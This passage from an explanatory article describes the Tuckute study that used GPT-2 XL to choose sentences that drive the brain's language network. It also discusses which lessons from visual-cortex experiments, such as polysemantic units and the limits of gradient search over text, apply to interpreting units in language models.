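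Tuckute and colleagues also worked out what the effective sentences had in common. They collected ratings from 3,600 people and used GPT-2 XL to estimate how predictable each sentence was. The language network responded more to surprising sentences and to those rated less grammatical or less plausible. None of these properties correlated very strongly with the responses, but they give people a simple description to test, which a weighted sum of GPT-2 XL's activations does not.

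### From visual cortex to language-model units

The researchers used GPT-2 XL's activations to predict a brain response, but they didn't test what any of its units detects, so the experiment isn't evidence about the model itself. Their target was also unusually uniform. The five regions of the brain network had similar preferences among sentences, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.83, so averaging their responses lost relatively little. A unit in a language model, by contrast, may respond to several unrelated things.

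Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for legal contracts and 9 for baseball scores. A search for the best input will end at a contract, and the 20 most activating passages may all be contracts too. Testing more contracts would never reveal the response to baseball scores. The same problem can arise with visual neurons, some of which Wang and Ponce found responded to seemingly unrelated objects. To find the response to baseball scores, a researcher has to sample passages from the whole range of activations, or search again while excluding anything like a contract.

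Text also makes the search itself harder. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't change "cat" slightly toward "dog". Language models represent each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers e, and the gradient shows how the activation changes when those numbers change a little. For a swap of one word for another, this gives only an estimate:

f(new) − f(old) ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∂f/∂e

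The estimate can be badly wrong because the two words may be far apart, so the program has to run the network on each promising swap to check it. It can't test every possible sequence either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10²⁸ sequences of six words.

Tuckute and colleagues also tried a gradient-based search that edited random sentences to raise or lower the predicted response. In two people, the sentences edited to raise the network's activity increased it by 57%, but those edited to suppress it did not lower it. Many edited sentences resembled lists of words, which the encoding model had never been fitted to. Early feature visualizations had a similar problem, where unrestricted search produced static. Choosing from existing sentences avoids this problem but limits the search to what people have already written.

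Some lessons from visual cortex therefore apply to language models directly, and others are only analogies:

| Inference | Support |
|---|---|
| Results for selected units may not hold for the rest | Follows from statistics, so it applies to any system |
| A unit's preferences may depend on conditions that the test held fixed | Shown in mice; must be checked for each kind of artificial network |
| A model fitted to some people can choose inputs that drive the same region in others | Measured with both images and sentences |
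| A unit's best input shows everything important that it responds to | Not supported even in visual cortex |
| Optimized text will work for language-model units about as often as MEIs do for V1 neurons | Analogy only |

Researchers can't assume that the 65% success rate in mouse V1 applies to language-model units, even though the methods look so similar. That rate depends on the threshold for reliable neurons, on the other 149 images and on how well the model predicts mouse neurons, and none of these has an obvious equivalent in a language model. To get a success rate for language-model units, researchers will have to measure it on a random sample of them.
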